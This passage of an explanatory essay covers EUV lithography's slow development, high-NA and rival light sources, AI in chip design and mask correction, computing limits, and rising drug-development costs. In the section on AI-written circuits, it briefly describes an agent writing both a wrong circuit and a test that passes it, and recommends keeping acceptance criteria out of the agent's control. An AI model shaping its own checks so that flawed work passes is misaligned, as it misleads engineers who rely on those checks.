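Funding shortages and supplier problems also delayed EUV. *ASML redefines EUV productivity roadmap* (2011) reports that ASML blamed a missed target that year on under-investment in the light source. Stefan Wurm of the industry research body Sematech thought progress sped up in 2011 because ASML put more resources into the source. Mizoguchi writes that Japan's national EUV research centre closed when its budget ended. This kind of delay was probably greatest in the eleven years between Kinoshita's talk and the American consortium, because few people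 believed in EUV enough to pay for it.

Some tests had a minimum duration. Fomenkov reports collectors that last more than 100 billion pulses, and at 50,000 pulses a second, checking that takes at least 23 days of continuous running. Benschop, who started ASML's EUV programme, says chipmakers also took one or two process generations to learn to use the machines, and had to adapt masks, light-sensitive films and design software along the way.

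No published records show exactly how much of the delay each of these causes explains. Customers' money arrived in 2012, yet the light source still produced only 40 to 60 watts in 2014. That could mean money was never the main problem, or that turning it into hardware takes years. The role of ideas is similarly unclear, since engineers often found out what was wrong only by running a machine until it failed. The difficulties were also hard to predict. ASML had expected the mirrors to be the hardest part, but the German optics company ZEISS solved that problem fairly quickly.

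Better computation could have removed some of the test cycles, and ASML has used it for that. According to I-Connect007, the company worked with Livermore on detailed plasma simulations of what experiments could not easily measure. The physics is still not fully worked out, and *Enhanced Extreme Ultraviolet Emission from Laser-heated Blow-Off Tin Plasmas* (2026) argues that improving efficiency depends on understanding how the plasma's motion affects its light. Other researchers hope to replace the carbon dioxide laser with solid-state lasers that use electricity more efficiently, and van Gerven reports an American project aiming for a tenfold gain in efficiency. Better design could therefore still lower the cost of the tin source.

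### High-aperture machines

ASML's next machines raise the numerical aperture (NA) from 0.33 to 0.55. The larger aperture makes features 40 per cent smaller but shrinks the depth of focus, which varies as λ/NA², to about a third. It also halves the area that one exposure covers, so makers of large chips must fit the design into half a field or stitch two exposures together. ASML and Intel are promoting a larger mask to solve this.

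AnySilicon, citing Reuters, reports that a high-aperture machine costs up to about $400 million, compared with around $180 million for an earlier EUV machine. Starting from the $12 million machine that Moore foresaw in 1995, the price has doubled roughly every six years, about half as fast as in the three decades before.

At equal speed, one high-aperture exposure costs as much in machine investment as 2.2 ordinary EUV exposures. If it replaces only two, the machine doesn't pay for itself through exposures alone. Any saving then has to come from fewer masks and etching steps, fewer defects and a shorter production cycle. ASML itself estimated in 2019 that the machines would more than halve the cost of multiple patterning.

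It also claimed at the time that 3 nm chips would need them. TrendForce reports that TSMC has not needed them even at 2 nm and plans to keep using ordinary EUV for several more generations. The resolution formula had not changed, but TSMC found other ways to use the older machine.

Intel has gone further, installing the first commercial high-aperture machine in Oregon in 2024. In July, ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) announced that Intel now uses the technology on some layers of a processor in volume production. Intel has qualified both kinds of EUV machine for those layers, with matching yields, so the product shows that the new machine works in a factory but not that the chip needs it. By September Intel had run more than a million wafers, including test wafers, through its high-aperture machines, according to ASML (2026).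 LaPedus's *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production* listed Micron, Samsung, SK hynix and TSMC as still evaluating the technology in July. ASML had forecast volume production for 2025, and its chief executive has since pointed to 2027 and 2028.

### Rival light sources

Several companies want to replace the tin source. The American start-up xLight proposes a free-electron laser. A particle accelerator brings electrons close to the speed of light, and rows of magnets with alternating poles shake them from side to side so that they emit light. No tin would dirty the mirrors, and operators could change the wavelength by changing the electrons' energy. One source would feed six ordinary and four high-aperture machines. This would spread the cost, but one failure could stop all ten.

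xLight's own slides say that it is building prototypes and first production parts. They describe a future machine at 4.5 nm, a third of today's wavelength, which the formula would reward with features a third the size. Mirrors made for 13.5 nm would not reflect that light, so it would need new optics as well.

Tau Systems hopes to shrink the accelerator by using plasma wakefields, which collider designers are also studying. Substrate wants to print with X-rays and has published images of patterns with features of about 12 nm. The images show resolution, but not how many wafers a machine can print in an hour or how many of the chips work. Van Gerven argues that now that ASML has demonstrated 1,000 watts, rivals can no longer win on power and will have to offer lower running costs, better reliability or a cheaper machine.

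Export controls prevent China from buying EUV machines, so it has stronger reasons to accept a worse one. Press reports in December 2025 described a complete prototype machine in Shenzhen that was expected to make working chips between 2028 and 2030. In October 2026 the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex exhibited an EUV light source. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) reports that the company claims 90 per cent of the source's components are Chinese and that mass production is three to five years away.

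According to EconoTimes' *Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai* (2026), Langdao lists more than 15 watts of EUV light from a 1,000-watt laser and over 100 hours of continuous running, but these are the company's own specifications, and nobody has confirmed that they describe the exhibited machine. The claimed output is 1.5 per cent of the laser's power, slightly better than ASML achieved in 2017, possibly because Langdao measures the light nearer the plasma, before the losses that ASML's figure includes. Taken at face value, 15 watts is a little more than ASML's customers had in 2012. ASML needed another five years to reach 250 watts, with the help of Cymer's engineers and its customers' money.

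## How much of chip progress can AI speed up?

Companies design most new chips for a process that a factory already runs, so they do not have to wait for a better lithography machine. The work is mostly thinking and computation until the design reaches the factory. Developing a new process is slower, because engineers have to make test wafers, measure them and adjust the recipe. AI could help with both, but most of the evidence so far concerns chip design.

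### From an idea to a working chip

Chips take years to design (Goldie and Mirhoseini, 2020, *Chip Design with Deep Reinforcement Learning*). The table gives the main steps in order, although in practice they overlap.

| Step | What happens | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Engineers decide what the chip must do and which parts it needs | Thinking and simulation |
| Logic design | They describe the circuits in code | Thinking |
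| Verification | They check that the code behaves as intended | Computation and human review |
| Physical layout | They place the circuits on the chip and route the wires | Computation and human review |
| Mask making | Software computes the mask patterns, and a machine draws them | Computation, then clock time |
| Wafer processing | The factory builds the chip layer by layer | Clock time |
| Testing | Engineers measure the finished chips | Mostly clock time |

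Companies seldom publish how long each step takes. *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2021) reports that engineers take months to decide where a chip's large blocks go during physical layout. A wafer later spends roughly three months or more in the factory.

If the finished chip has a serious fault, engineers have to correct the design, order new masks and wait for new wafers. *Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026) cites a 2024 industry survey in which only 14 per cent of chip projects reported success with their first silicon and 75 per cent ran late. The figures are rough because participants reported their own results and a vendor sponsored the survey.

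As an invented example, suppose that designing a chip takes 18 months, each round of making masks and wafers and testing the chips takes six, and correcting a fault takes two. A chip that works the first time takes 24 months, and one that needs a second attempt takes 32. An AI that doubled the speed of design and correction would cut the 32 months to 22. If it also caught the fault before manufacture, the project would take 15 months. AI can't shorten the six-month round, but it can make a second one unnecessary.

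### Developing a new process

Every trial of a process change needs new wafers. If each trial took a full three-month pass through the factory, the five to seven years TSMC needs for a new node would allow at most 20 to 28 trials in a row. Engineers learn faster by running many variants at once and testing a few steps without finishing the wafer, but a trial that depends on an earlier result still has to wait for it.

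AI could speed up simulating the process and analysing the measurements, because both are computation. Choosing better trials would save more time. Each full pass engineers could skip would save about three months if later work was waiting for it.

### How AI places blocks on a chip

The best-known and most disputed use of AI in chip design is macro placement. Macros are large ready-made blocks, such as memory arrays, and their positions constrain where everything else on the chip can go. There are far too many possible arrangements to check one by one.

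Mirhoseini and colleagues, a team at Google, trained a program to do this by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from scores for its own attempts. Their software divides the chip's surface into a grid and groups the small logic cells into clusters. The program then puts the macros on the grid one at a time. After it places the last one, a conventional algorithm positions the clusters, and the software calculates a cost:

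cost = wire length + 0.5 × density + 0.5 × congestion

Density measures how tightly the layout packs its parts, and congestion measures how many wires compete for the same space. Outside testers used these weights, partly on advice from a Google engineer. The program gets a higher reward for a lower cost score, so over many attempts it learns to produce layouts with lower scores. It can also train on other chips beforehand, which Google calls pre-training.

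Each layout's score is only a proxy for its real speed, power and area. Measuring those means placing every cell and routing every wire, which takes too long to repeat after each attempt.

The Google team claimed that in under six hours its method produced layouts "superior or comparable to those produced by humans in all key metrics". The team also reported better results than simulated annealing, an older method that moves blocks around at random and accepts fewer bad moves as it runs.

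### The dispute

In 2022 another group at Google claimed that a well-implemented version of simulated annealing beat the new method. An internal committee declined to publish the group's paper, saying the data did not support the conclusions. The next year, researchers at the University of California, San Diego, published their own reconstruction of the method and reached a conclusion similar to the dissenting group's.

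Nature opened an investigation into the original paper in 2023 and closed it in 2024 with an addendum but no correction. Igor Markov, who co-wrote the dissenting Google paper, still argued in *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (2024) that the Nature paper had withheld critical steps and most of the inputs needed to reproduce it.

In *That Chip Has Sailed*, Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) replied that the San Diego team had not run Google's method properly, because it skipped pre-training, used one-twentieth as many experience-gathering processes, and stopped training too soon. The team's test chips also used 45 nm and 12 nm technology, while Google's were below 7 nm. They added that Markov worked for Synopsys, which licenses competing software.

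The San Diego team then repeated its tests to address most of these objections. In *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023, revised in late 2025), Cheng, Kahng and colleagues used the model Google had pre-trained on 20 blocks of its own chips, doubled the recommended amount of training, and added 7 nm designs, including one Google had released. They still ran half as many experience-gathering processes as Google, but argue from Google's documentation that this only slows training.

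The table shows their results for BlackParrot, a four-core processor design, on a 45 nm process. In the processor-hours, one graphics processor counts as ten ordinary ones. The timing shortfall is the total time by which signals arrive late, so smaller is better.

| Method | Run time | Processor-hours | Wire length | Timing shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's pre-trained model | 64 hours | 21,507 | 33.2 m | 1,487 ns |
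| Simulated annealing | 11 hours | 896 | 28.9 m | 3,013 ns |
| RePlAce, an academic program | 19 minutes | 0.3 | 26.9 m | 868 ns |
| Cadence's commercial tool | 20 minutes | 2.6 | 23.1 m | 356 ns |
| Human experts | under 12 hours | | 25.9 m | 322 ns |

Cheng and colleagues estimate that their hardware trained about 2.6 times more slowly than Google's. By that estimate, Google's model would still have needed about 25 hours on Google's hardware.

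Across nine combinations of design and process, annealing produced shorter wires than Google's pre-trained model in seven cases, while Google's model had better timing in six. Cadence's tool produced the shortest wires in eight. On the two larger designs, human experts did better than Google's model in five of six cases.

Pre-training did help on a 532-macro design, where the method failed to learn anything useful from scratch but succeeded when it started from Google's pre-trained model. The pre-trained run still took 189 hours, compared with ten for annealing, and its wires were 14 per cent longer.

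Google's researchers consider the comparison with commercial tools unfair because the software came out years after their method. Cheng and colleagues tested this objection by running the 2019 version of Cadence's tool on one design and got similar results. Goldie and colleagues also report a blind test inside Google in May 2020, in which their method beat one leading commercial tool 13 to 4, with three ties, and another 15 to 1, with four ties. Software licences prevent Goldie's team from publishing the details, so outsiders can't resolve the contradiction.

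Much of the disagreement is about whether the stand-in cost predicts the quality of the finished chip. Cheng and colleagues took 30 layouts of one design with low stand-in costs and completed each one. The rank correlation between the stand-in cost and the final wire length was 0.40, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relationship. For the two measures of timing, it was 0.05 and 0.09. Google's researchers had rejected a similar finding in the earlier study as flawed.

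Other researchers using reinforcement learning for placement have since described the same weakness. *DiversePlace* (2026) calls the scores available at this stage imperfect proxies. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) suggests that a poorly designed reward may be keeping such methods below expert level.

Google almost certainly uses the method. Goldie and colleagues list 10 of its layouts in one generation of Google's AI chips, 15 in another and 25 in a third, plus seven in a data-centre processor. They say the chip team took a long time to trust it, even after its layouts scored better than human ones. Researchers still dispute whether it beats the alternatives. As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no journal or conference paper in which others had successfully reproduced it, and the blocks from Google's own chips are not public.

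In Sequoia Capital's *How Ricursive Intelligence's Founders are Using AI to Shape The Future*, Goldie and Mirhoseini, who have since founded the chip-design company Ricursive Intelligence, repeat the claim that AI cut chip layout from months to hours. But experts took less than 12 hours for each of the San Diego test designs. Those were public research designs, and a layout for a commercial chip may go through many more revisions, so the months and the 12 hours are probably times for different jobs.

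### Circuits written by AI

AI agents can now also write the code that describes a circuit, check it and fix errors. Wang collects companies' claims about these tools. Synopsys reports that one workflow produces checked code up to 50 times faster, and Cadence reports productivity gains on selected early design tasks. These figures come from the sellers, and each covers a different task with a different starting point, so they cannot be multiplied together or read as a cut in the time to deliver a chip.

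*CHIA* (2026), which describes software for AI-driven chip research, cites two papers about an agent called Design Conductor. According to their titles, the agent built a processor that can run Linux and, in 80 hours, an AI accelerator. These claims are about designs, and neither title mentions a manufactured chip.

Independent tests have become more realistic. In early ones, a model wrote a small circuit, which was compared with a reference. In newer ones, models work on bugs from real hardware projects, or an agent must carry a design from specification to layout on a fixed budget. Wang thinks even these do not show whether agents help teams maintain a design for years or produce working chips.

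Writing changes faster may not save much time because each one also needs checking. Suppose a change takes one day to write and four days to check. If AI writes it 50 times faster, the total falls from five days to just over four. Wang argues that checking time depends on how much earlier evidence a change makes obsolete, which has little to do with the change's length. Altering one line in a signal that reaches much of the chip can force engineers to redo the layout and its timing, while a long rewrite behind a stable interface may leave most earlier checks valid.

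AI can speed up checking too, but an agent that misreads a requirement may write both a wrong circuit and a test that the circuit passes. Wang therefore recommends that the design's owner control the acceptance criteria, so that the agent cannot change them. Agents can also produce more variants than the checking software, its licences and the engineers can process. AI could probably save the most calendar time in verification, since catching a fault there can avoid a second manufacturing run, but that saving depends much more on reliable checks than on how fast agents write.

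### Why masks need distorting

Diffraction keeps light from reproducing the mask's pattern faithfully. Corners come out rounded, lines come out too short and neighbouring lines affect each other. Mask makers compensate by distorting the pattern in advance. For example, they may widen the end of a line into a hammerhead shape so that the line prints at its full length.

The usual method, optical proximity correction, divides the edges of each shape into short segments. Software then repeatedly simulates how the mask will print, measures how far each printed edge is from its target, moves the segments and checks that a machine can still make the mask. A modern chip has trillions of shapes, which makes this the largest computing job in chip manufacturing, according to *Transforming Computational Lithography with AC and AI* (Mukhopadhyay, Yang and colleagues, 2026).

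Inverse lithography starts from the pattern the chipmaker wants and adjusts the whole mask until the simulated print matches it as closely as possible, without requiring straight edges. The resulting curved masks print better over a wider range of conditions, but typically take about ten times as much computation. Yang and Ren (2024), in *GPU-Accelerated Inverse Lithography Towards High Quality Curvy Mask Generation*, explain that newer mask-writing machines can draw the curves. Checking that curved shapes obey the manufacturing rules is a major obstacle to large-scale use.

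Graphics processors can simulate the light quickly, but simulation often accounts for only about half the running time. By Amdahl's law, even instant simulation would then make the whole job only twice as fast. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, from the chip designer NVIDIA and the Belgian research centre IMEC, therefore moved the geometry and rule checks to graphics processors as well. On 25 test layouts, the job ran 34 times faster on average than on ordinary processors.

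They then trained a neural network to predict the corrected mask. Starting from its prediction halved the number of cycles and made the job another 1.7 times faster, for a total speedup of 57 times. The comparison leaves out the time spent training the network.

The team used some of the extra speed to make better masks. Ordinary processors had corrected the pattern only for perfect focus, because covering other focus settings took too much computation. The new software allowed for focus errors in both directions and, with the neural network's help, still ran 24 times faster than the old method. On real wafers, the range of focus over which patterns printed acceptably grew from 59 to 80 nm, and the average error in feature width across the focus range fell from 3.7 to 3.0 nm. NVIDIA sells the processors, and the test covered only 22 square millimetres, but printing on silicon is stronger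 evidence than a simulation.

The paper describes a dramatically shorter path from design to production, but its measurements cover computing time and print quality, not calendar time. Its cost comparison assumes that data centres with graphics processors and those with ordinary processors both process 30 layers a day. Graphics processors do this with 2.9 megawatts instead of 37.6 and cut the computing cost per layer by a factor of 5.7. A chipmaker that already has enough ordinary processors would mainly save electricity and money.

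A chipmaker short of computing power could also save some time. If the mask computation for a chip took two weeks, a 57-fold speed-up would cut it to six hours, but the wafers would still take three months. Better masks might save more time by removing the need to correct them and print again, but the experiment did not test that.

### How much room chips have left

AI tools help design chips, but factories still have to make them. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which the research group calls a rough note, distinguishes between chip technology and chip production. Better technology lets each chip do more work per unit of energy, while making more chips takes factories, machines and electricity. If an AI designs a better chip for an existing manufacturing process, current factories can produce more computing power without the years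 it takes to build a new one.

Forethought measures technology in calculations per joule. Today's chips manage about 10¹³. Citing the research group Epoch, it puts the remaining improvement within the current kind of chip at about 200-fold. The ultimate limit for ordinary computing comes from Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. One joule can pay for at most about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures. If a simple calculation erases about ten bits, the limit is

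3 × 10²⁰ / 10 = 3 × 10¹⁹ calculations per joule

This is 3 million times today's figure. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in principle go further.

If efficiency doubled every two years, chips would use up the 200-fold improvement in about 15 years and reach the Landauer limit in about 43. The physical limit is therefore still far off, but going beyond the 200-fold improvement would take new kinds of devices, and developing those requires more test wafers.

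For production, Forethought estimates that AI chips could use about 100 times their present share of electricity, and that solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times today's energy. Together these would allow 300,000 times as much computing at today's efficiency. The estimate deliberately leaves out human constraints and does not cover how fast anyone could build the factories.

### What AI has shortened so far

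The best-documented saving is a 57-fold speed-up in mask correction. Most of it came from moving the software to graphics processors, and the neural network added the last factor of 1.7. Google reports cutting macro placement from months to hours, but in the public tests a commercial tool produced the shortest wires in eight of nine cases and never needed more than two hours. For AI-written circuits, the 50-fold figure is a vendor's upper limit for one workflow.

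Wang finds no comparable multi-year public record of how quickly hardware teams complete accepted design changes. Without one, outsiders can't tell how much these savings bring forward a chip's delivery date.

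## Why has each new drug cost more than the last?

Drug companies often learn that a drug doesn't work only after years of giving it to patients, whereas engineers who find a fault in a new chip can order new masks and try again within months. Nearly nine in ten drugs tested in people never reach the market. The trials that determine whether a drug works can involve thousands of patients and cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

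### Eroom's law

In 2012 Jack Scannell and his co-authors reported that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. They named the trend Eroom's law, after Moore's law with "Moore" spelled backwards. Halving at that rate over the 60 years to 2010 gives about a hundredfold fall (2^(60/9)), the same figure Scannell gives in a later essay for the OECD.

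The calculation divides the number of new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves each year by the industry's research spending. Both numbers are crude. *Research and Development in the Pharmaceutical Industry*, a 2021 report by the US Congressional Budget Office, uses similar data and explains their limits. The approval count doesn't reflect how well a drug works or how many people it helps. The usual spending figures come from members of the trade association PhRMA, who account for perhaps 75 to 85 per cent of the industry's total. The figures include trials of new uses for old drugs and trials run for marketing, but leave out publicly funded research, which contributed in some way to every drug approved between 2010 and 2016.

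Timing also distorts the ratio, because a drug approved this year reflects a decade or more of earlier spending. A surge in research budgets lowers the ratio long before the extra money can produce new drugs.

### The trend since 2010

The decline in productivity stopped at about the time Scannell's data ended. *Breaking Eroom's Law* (Ringel, Scannell and colleagues, 2020) reported an upturn, and *Journal Club* (Pande, Richardson and Conde, 2020) describes 2010 as the apparent turning point. Scannell has more recently been less optimistic, saying in an interview with Lubroth, *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, that the number of drugs per billion dollars has "bumped around flat" since 2010.

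Drug approvals have risen. The FDA approved an average of 38 new drugs a year in the 2010s, 60 per cent more than in the previous decade, with a peak of 59 in 2018. BioCentury's *FDA approves seven NMEs in December* (2026) gives 55 for 2023, 50 for 2024 and 46 for 2025. The FDA's *Novel Drug Approvals for 2026* (2026) listed 46 by 9 October, while DCAT Value Chain Insights' *Small-Molecule Drugs & Product Innovation* (2025) gives 36 by mid-November the year before.

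Spending has risen too. PhRMA's members spent $104 billion in 2024, according to the software vendor IntuitionLabs, which works out at about $2.1 billion for each drug approved that year. *Decelerating change in the pharmaceutical industry*, a physicist's post about the 2012 paper on the blog Soft Machines, puts the cost per drug at $2.17 billion in 2010. If that cost had kept doubling every nine years, it would have passed $6 billion by 2024, before inflation.

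Some of the improvement may come from a change in what companies develop. FDA's *Advancing Health Through Innovation* reports that half of the drugs approved in 2025 had a special status for rare diseases. Two of the 2026 approvals treat the same extremely rare disease, in which soft tissue turns to bone, and each counts as much as a new cholesterol drug that millions might take. The number of approvals can therefore hold steady while the number of patients who benefit falls, or the other way round.

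### What one drug costs

Estimates of the average cost of a new drug range from under $1 billion to $2.6 billion or more. CBO compares three studies, all of which include the cost of failed drugs. The table gives their results in 2019 dollars.

| Study | Sample | Average cost | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen (2016) | 106 drugs from 10 large firms | $2.3 billion | |
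| Wouters, McKee and Luyten (2020) | 63 drugs from 47 firms, many of them small | $1.2 billion | $0.9 billion |
| Prasad and Mailankody (2017) | 10 cancer drugs from firms with no earlier approvals | $0.9 billion | $0.8 billion |

Failures account for much of the cost in every study. In the DiMasi study, companies spent an average of $28 million on a drug's phase I trial, which checks safety in a small group. They spent $65 million on phase II, which tests the drug in patients, and $282 million on phase III, which measures how well it works in a larger number of them. A drug that goes through all three costs $375 million to test. But of every 100 drugs that enter phase I, about 60 reach phase II, 21 reach phase III and 12 win approval. The total bill for the 100 is

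100 × $28m + 60 × $65m + 21 × $282m ≈ $12.6 billion

Dividing by 12 gives about $1.05 billion for each approved drug, nearly three times the cost of testing the drug itself. Laboratory and animal work adds $474 million, because companies also pay for many candidates that never reach human trials.

The cost of capital is the return a company gives up by putting its money into research. At 7 per cent a year, a dollar spent ten years before approval counts as $1.97, and at 10.5 per cent it counts as $2.71. DiMasi's team used the higher rate for its best-known figure, $2.56 billion in 2013 dollars, of which companies spent only about $1.4 billion. Converted to 2019 dollars, that figure is about $2.8 billion, and using 7 per cent lowers it to the $2.3 billion in the table. The cost of capital is a real cost to investors, so delay makes a drug more expensive even if nobody does any extra work.

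The studies also used different samples. DiMasi's came from large firms that supplied confidential data, which outsiders can't check, and the Tufts University centre where he works gets some of its funding from the industry. But an independent attempt to replicate an earlier version of the study found similar results. Wouters's team used public accounts, which over-represent small companies and drugs for rare diseases. Prasad and Mailankody left out firms that never got a drug approved, so they undercounted failures. CBO has not chosen one estimate over the others, and its *Drug Development Model* (2025) draws on both the DiMasi and Wouters studies.

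Estimates also differ in which costs they include. Applied Clinical Trials (2025) quotes researchers who point out that some studies stop at a drug's first approval while others include later trials, and that many count only clinical work. ASPE, a research office in the US health department, put the average out-of-pocket cost at only $172.7 million per drug, before accounting for failures.

Comparing studies by the same team is a safer way to measure the trend. DiMasi's group estimated the cost at $802 million in 2003, equal to $1.04 billion in 2013 dollars. Its 2016 estimate is 145 per cent higher, a rise of 8.5 per cent a year, at which rate the cost doubles every eight and a half years. DiMasi attributes most of the rise to more failures and more spending on each drug. Larger and more complex trials are likely reasons for the higher spending, according to Applied Clinical Trials.

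### The size of a trial

A trial has to distinguish a drug's effect from the ordinary differences between patients. In the simplest design, one group of n patients (an arm) takes the new drug and another group of n takes something else. Let σ be the standard deviation of the outcome, which measures how much it varies between patients, and δ the difference between the arms that the trial needs to detect.

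The average of n patients varies by chance by about σ/√n, and the difference between two such averages varies by σ√(2/n). By convention, researchers claim an effect only if the difference exceeds 1.96 of these units, which a useless drug would manage only 5 per cent of the time. A drug that works needs a true effect 0.84 units above that threshold, or 2.8 units in all, to have an 80 per cent chance of passing. Setting δ equal to 2.8σ√(2/n) and solving for n gives

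n = 2 × 2.8² × σ²/δ² ≈ 16σ²/δ²

To detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, a trial needs 16/0.2² = 400 patients per arm, or 800 in total. For an effect of 0.1, it needs 1,600 per arm, or 3,200 in total. Halving the effect quadruples the number of patients needed, for the same reason that physicists need four times as many collisions to double the sensitivity of a search.

This formula is why old drugs make new ones expensive to test. Scannell calls it the "better than the Beatles" problem: a songwriter would struggle if every new song had to beat the Beatles and their records were almost free. Suppose an old drug improves patients' condition by 0.4 standard deviations compared with a placebo, and a new one improves it by 0.5. A trial needs 64 patients per arm to show that the new drug beats a placebo, but 1,600, or 25 times as many, to show that it beats the old drug, because the difference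 is only 0.1.

Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, point out that existing drugs reduce the value of an undiscovered drug without making it harder to discover. That is true in the laboratory, but proving that a new drug improves on existing ones is harder because it takes more patients.

Better cancer treatment also makes new trials take longer. Many cancer trials need a certain number of deaths before they can show whether a drug extends life. Suppose a trial needs 300 deaths and enrols 1,000 patients. If 30 per cent of them die within a year, the trial takes a year. If better treatment has halved that rate, the trial takes a little over two years, or needs about twice as many patients to finish in one. CBO gives this as one reason cancer trials have become larger or longer.

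More thinking cannot reduce the number of patients a trial needs once the effect, spread and design are fixed. But a more effective drug needs fewer patients. Newer hepatitis C drugs cure about 95 per cent of patients, far more than the older treatments did. If the older treatment cured half, the formula gives about 12 patients per arm. A company would still have to test many more people for safety, because about 3,000 people must take a drug to give a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one person in 1,000.

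### Regulators and budgets

Scannell's 2012 paper named the "cautious regulator" as a second cause of Eroom's law. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects, the US Congress required companies to prove that their drugs worked. Scannell argues that each later scandal tightened the rules, which rarely loosen again. He told Lubroth that he might now rename this cause, because regulators reflect what the public expects and few people would want to return to the way doctors treated trial patients in 1950. Some of the extra cost therefore buys safer drugs and better treatment of volunteers, neither of which raises the number of approvals.

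Scannell's third cause is a habit of solving problems by adding money and people. Drug research earned unusually high returns from at least the 1960s until about 2000, so companies had little reason to economise. Scannell thinks the habit has probably weakened now that returns have fallen. But research spending has risen relative to sales, from about 13 per cent of companies' net revenue in the early 2000s to more than 25 per cent in 2018 and 2019. CBO suggests several possible reasons, including better scientific opportunities and more expensive staff and equipment, but has not worked out how much each contributes.

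The cost of developing a drug also depends partly on what buyers will pay. Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for older people, began covering prescriptions in 2006. Between 2003 and 2010, the number of drugs entering phase I trials rose by about half in the classes that sell well to its members. Scannell thinks high cancer drug prices have had a similar effect, drawing so many companies to the same few targets that more drugs now fail, although he says he has not seen a proper analysis. If he is right, some of the spending behind Eroom's law went to duplicated work, which raises the cost per approved drug even if the biology is no harder.

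### Tests that mislead

The fourth cause is what Scannell calls the brute-force bias, the belief that testing more molecules faster will produce more drugs. Scannell and Bosley cite an estimate that chemists became able to make about 800 times as many molecules a year during the 1980s and 1990s. Automated screening has also cut the cost of testing a collection of molecules tenfold since the mid-1990s. Despite both advances, the number of new drugs per dollar spent kept falling.

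Scannell and Bosley propose that new drugs have become more expensive because companies have been using worse tests to choose candidates. A common alternative explanation is that earlier researchers found the easy drugs first. Scannell and Bosley consider this nearly circular, because its supporters usually infer how hard the remaining drugs are to find from how much research now costs.

They define a test's predictive validity as how well its ranking of candidates matches the ranking that later, more definitive trials would give, and measure it by the correlation between the two, ρ. In their model, every candidate has a laboratory test score, y, and a score for how it would really perform in people, r. Both scores follow a bell curve, with correlation ρ. The company develops only candidates whose y exceeds a threshold, and a candidate succeeds if its r exceeds another threshold. Screening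 more molecules lets the company set a stricter laboratory threshold and keep, say, only the best one in 10,000.

The table shows the percentage of chosen candidates that succeed in the model when 1 per cent of all candidates would succeed.

| Predictive validity (ρ) | Keep the best 1 in 1,000 | Keep the best 1 in 10,000 | Keep the best 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.4 | 14 | 21 | 28 |
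| 0.5 | 23 | 35 | 46 |
| 0.6 | 35 | 52 | 67 |

If the correlation between a test's results and how well drugs work in patients is 0.4, screening ten times as many molecules raises the success rate from 14 to 21 per cent. Improving the correlation to 0.5 instead raises the rate to 23 per cent with no extra screening. At a correlation of 0.1, even a hundredfold increase in screening barely raises the success rate. Scannell and Bosley find that a change of 0.1 in the correlation, which many drug researchers would dismiss as noise, can offset a tenfold or even hundredfold change in the number of molecules tested. The two improvements also reinforce each other, so screening more molecules helps a lot once the test is good.

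Adding a second test can lower the share of chosen candidates that succeed if it agrees closely with the first test but poorly with results in people. For example, a company that checks its mouse results in a similar mouse may become more confident in a drug without learning more about whether it works in people.

Scannell and Bosley suspect that the best tests fall out of use because they work. A test that predicts human results well soon leads to good drugs, which leave less reason to work on that disease. In the early 1970s, for example, chemists developing drugs against stomach acid could measure acid production in live animals, along with side effects and how long the drug lasted. Each round of testing was slow but very informative. Diseases that still lack good drugs, including many that destroy nerve cells, tend to have poor animal models.

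The mathematics is sound, and the paper reports mostly similar results with other distributions. The historical claim is less certain because nobody has measured the average validity of laboratory tests decade by decade, and researchers usually learn how valid a test is only after many of the drugs it selected have succeeded or failed. Evidence on failure rates is also mixed. DiMasi's team found that fewer than 12 per cent of drugs entering trials won approval, compared with more than 20 per cent for drugs of the 1980s and 1990s, but CBO cites other evidence that success rates have not declined.

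Bad tests persist partly because of incentives. Scannell says that researchers rarely call their own models poor because they fear managers will cancel their projects. A company that pays for a better model may also lose the benefit once it publishes early trial results, since competitors can then pursue the same target without building the model. He also says that training AI on data from poor biological models simply produces wrong answers faster.

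### What choosing better would save

Biology makes human disease hard to imitate in a dish or a mouse, but researchers choose which imitation to use. Most of the cost of failure therefore depends on design choices. That cost can be roughly estimated from the trial averages above, using a method Scannell described to Lubroth that separates good drugs from bad ones at every phase.

Suppose that 12 of the 100 drugs entering phase I are good and pass every phase, while the 88 bad ones pass phases I and II at the rates implied by the averages. If better laboratory models doubled the number of good drugs to 24, about 65 drugs would reach phase II and 32 would reach phase III. The total cost would rise to $16 billion, but the cost per approved drug would fall from $1.05 billion to about $670 million.

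So doubling the share of good drugs cuts the cost by a little over a third. The saving is less than half because each success still needs its own phase III trial, the most expensive of the three phases. With perfect selection the cost would fall to $375 million, the price of testing only the drugs that work. Perfect selection would reduce development time by less, because every successful drug would still need human trials, which took an average of about eight years in DiMasi's sample.

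## Can AI make clinical trials shorter or smaller?

AI could speed up drug development by supplying drugs that fail less often or by making each trial quicker. There is some evidence on failure rates, because companies have tested AI-discovered drugs in people since about 2015.

### How AI-discovered drugs have done

The most cited analysis, published in 2024, is by Jayatunga and colleagues, and ProMarket attributes it to the consultancy BCG. They searched the pipelines of more than 100 biotech companies built around AI and found 75 drugs that had entered trials. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine*, a review of kidney-disease research, reports that only 24 had finished phase I by the end of 2023, and ten had finished phase II. Because these numbers are small, the table includes 95 per cent confidence intervals for the success rates.

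| Phase | AI-discovered drugs that succeeded | Plausible range | Usual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| I (mainly safety) | 21 of 24, or 88% | 68–97% | 40–70% |
| II (first test of whether it works) | 4 of 10, or 40% | 12–74% | 29–40% |

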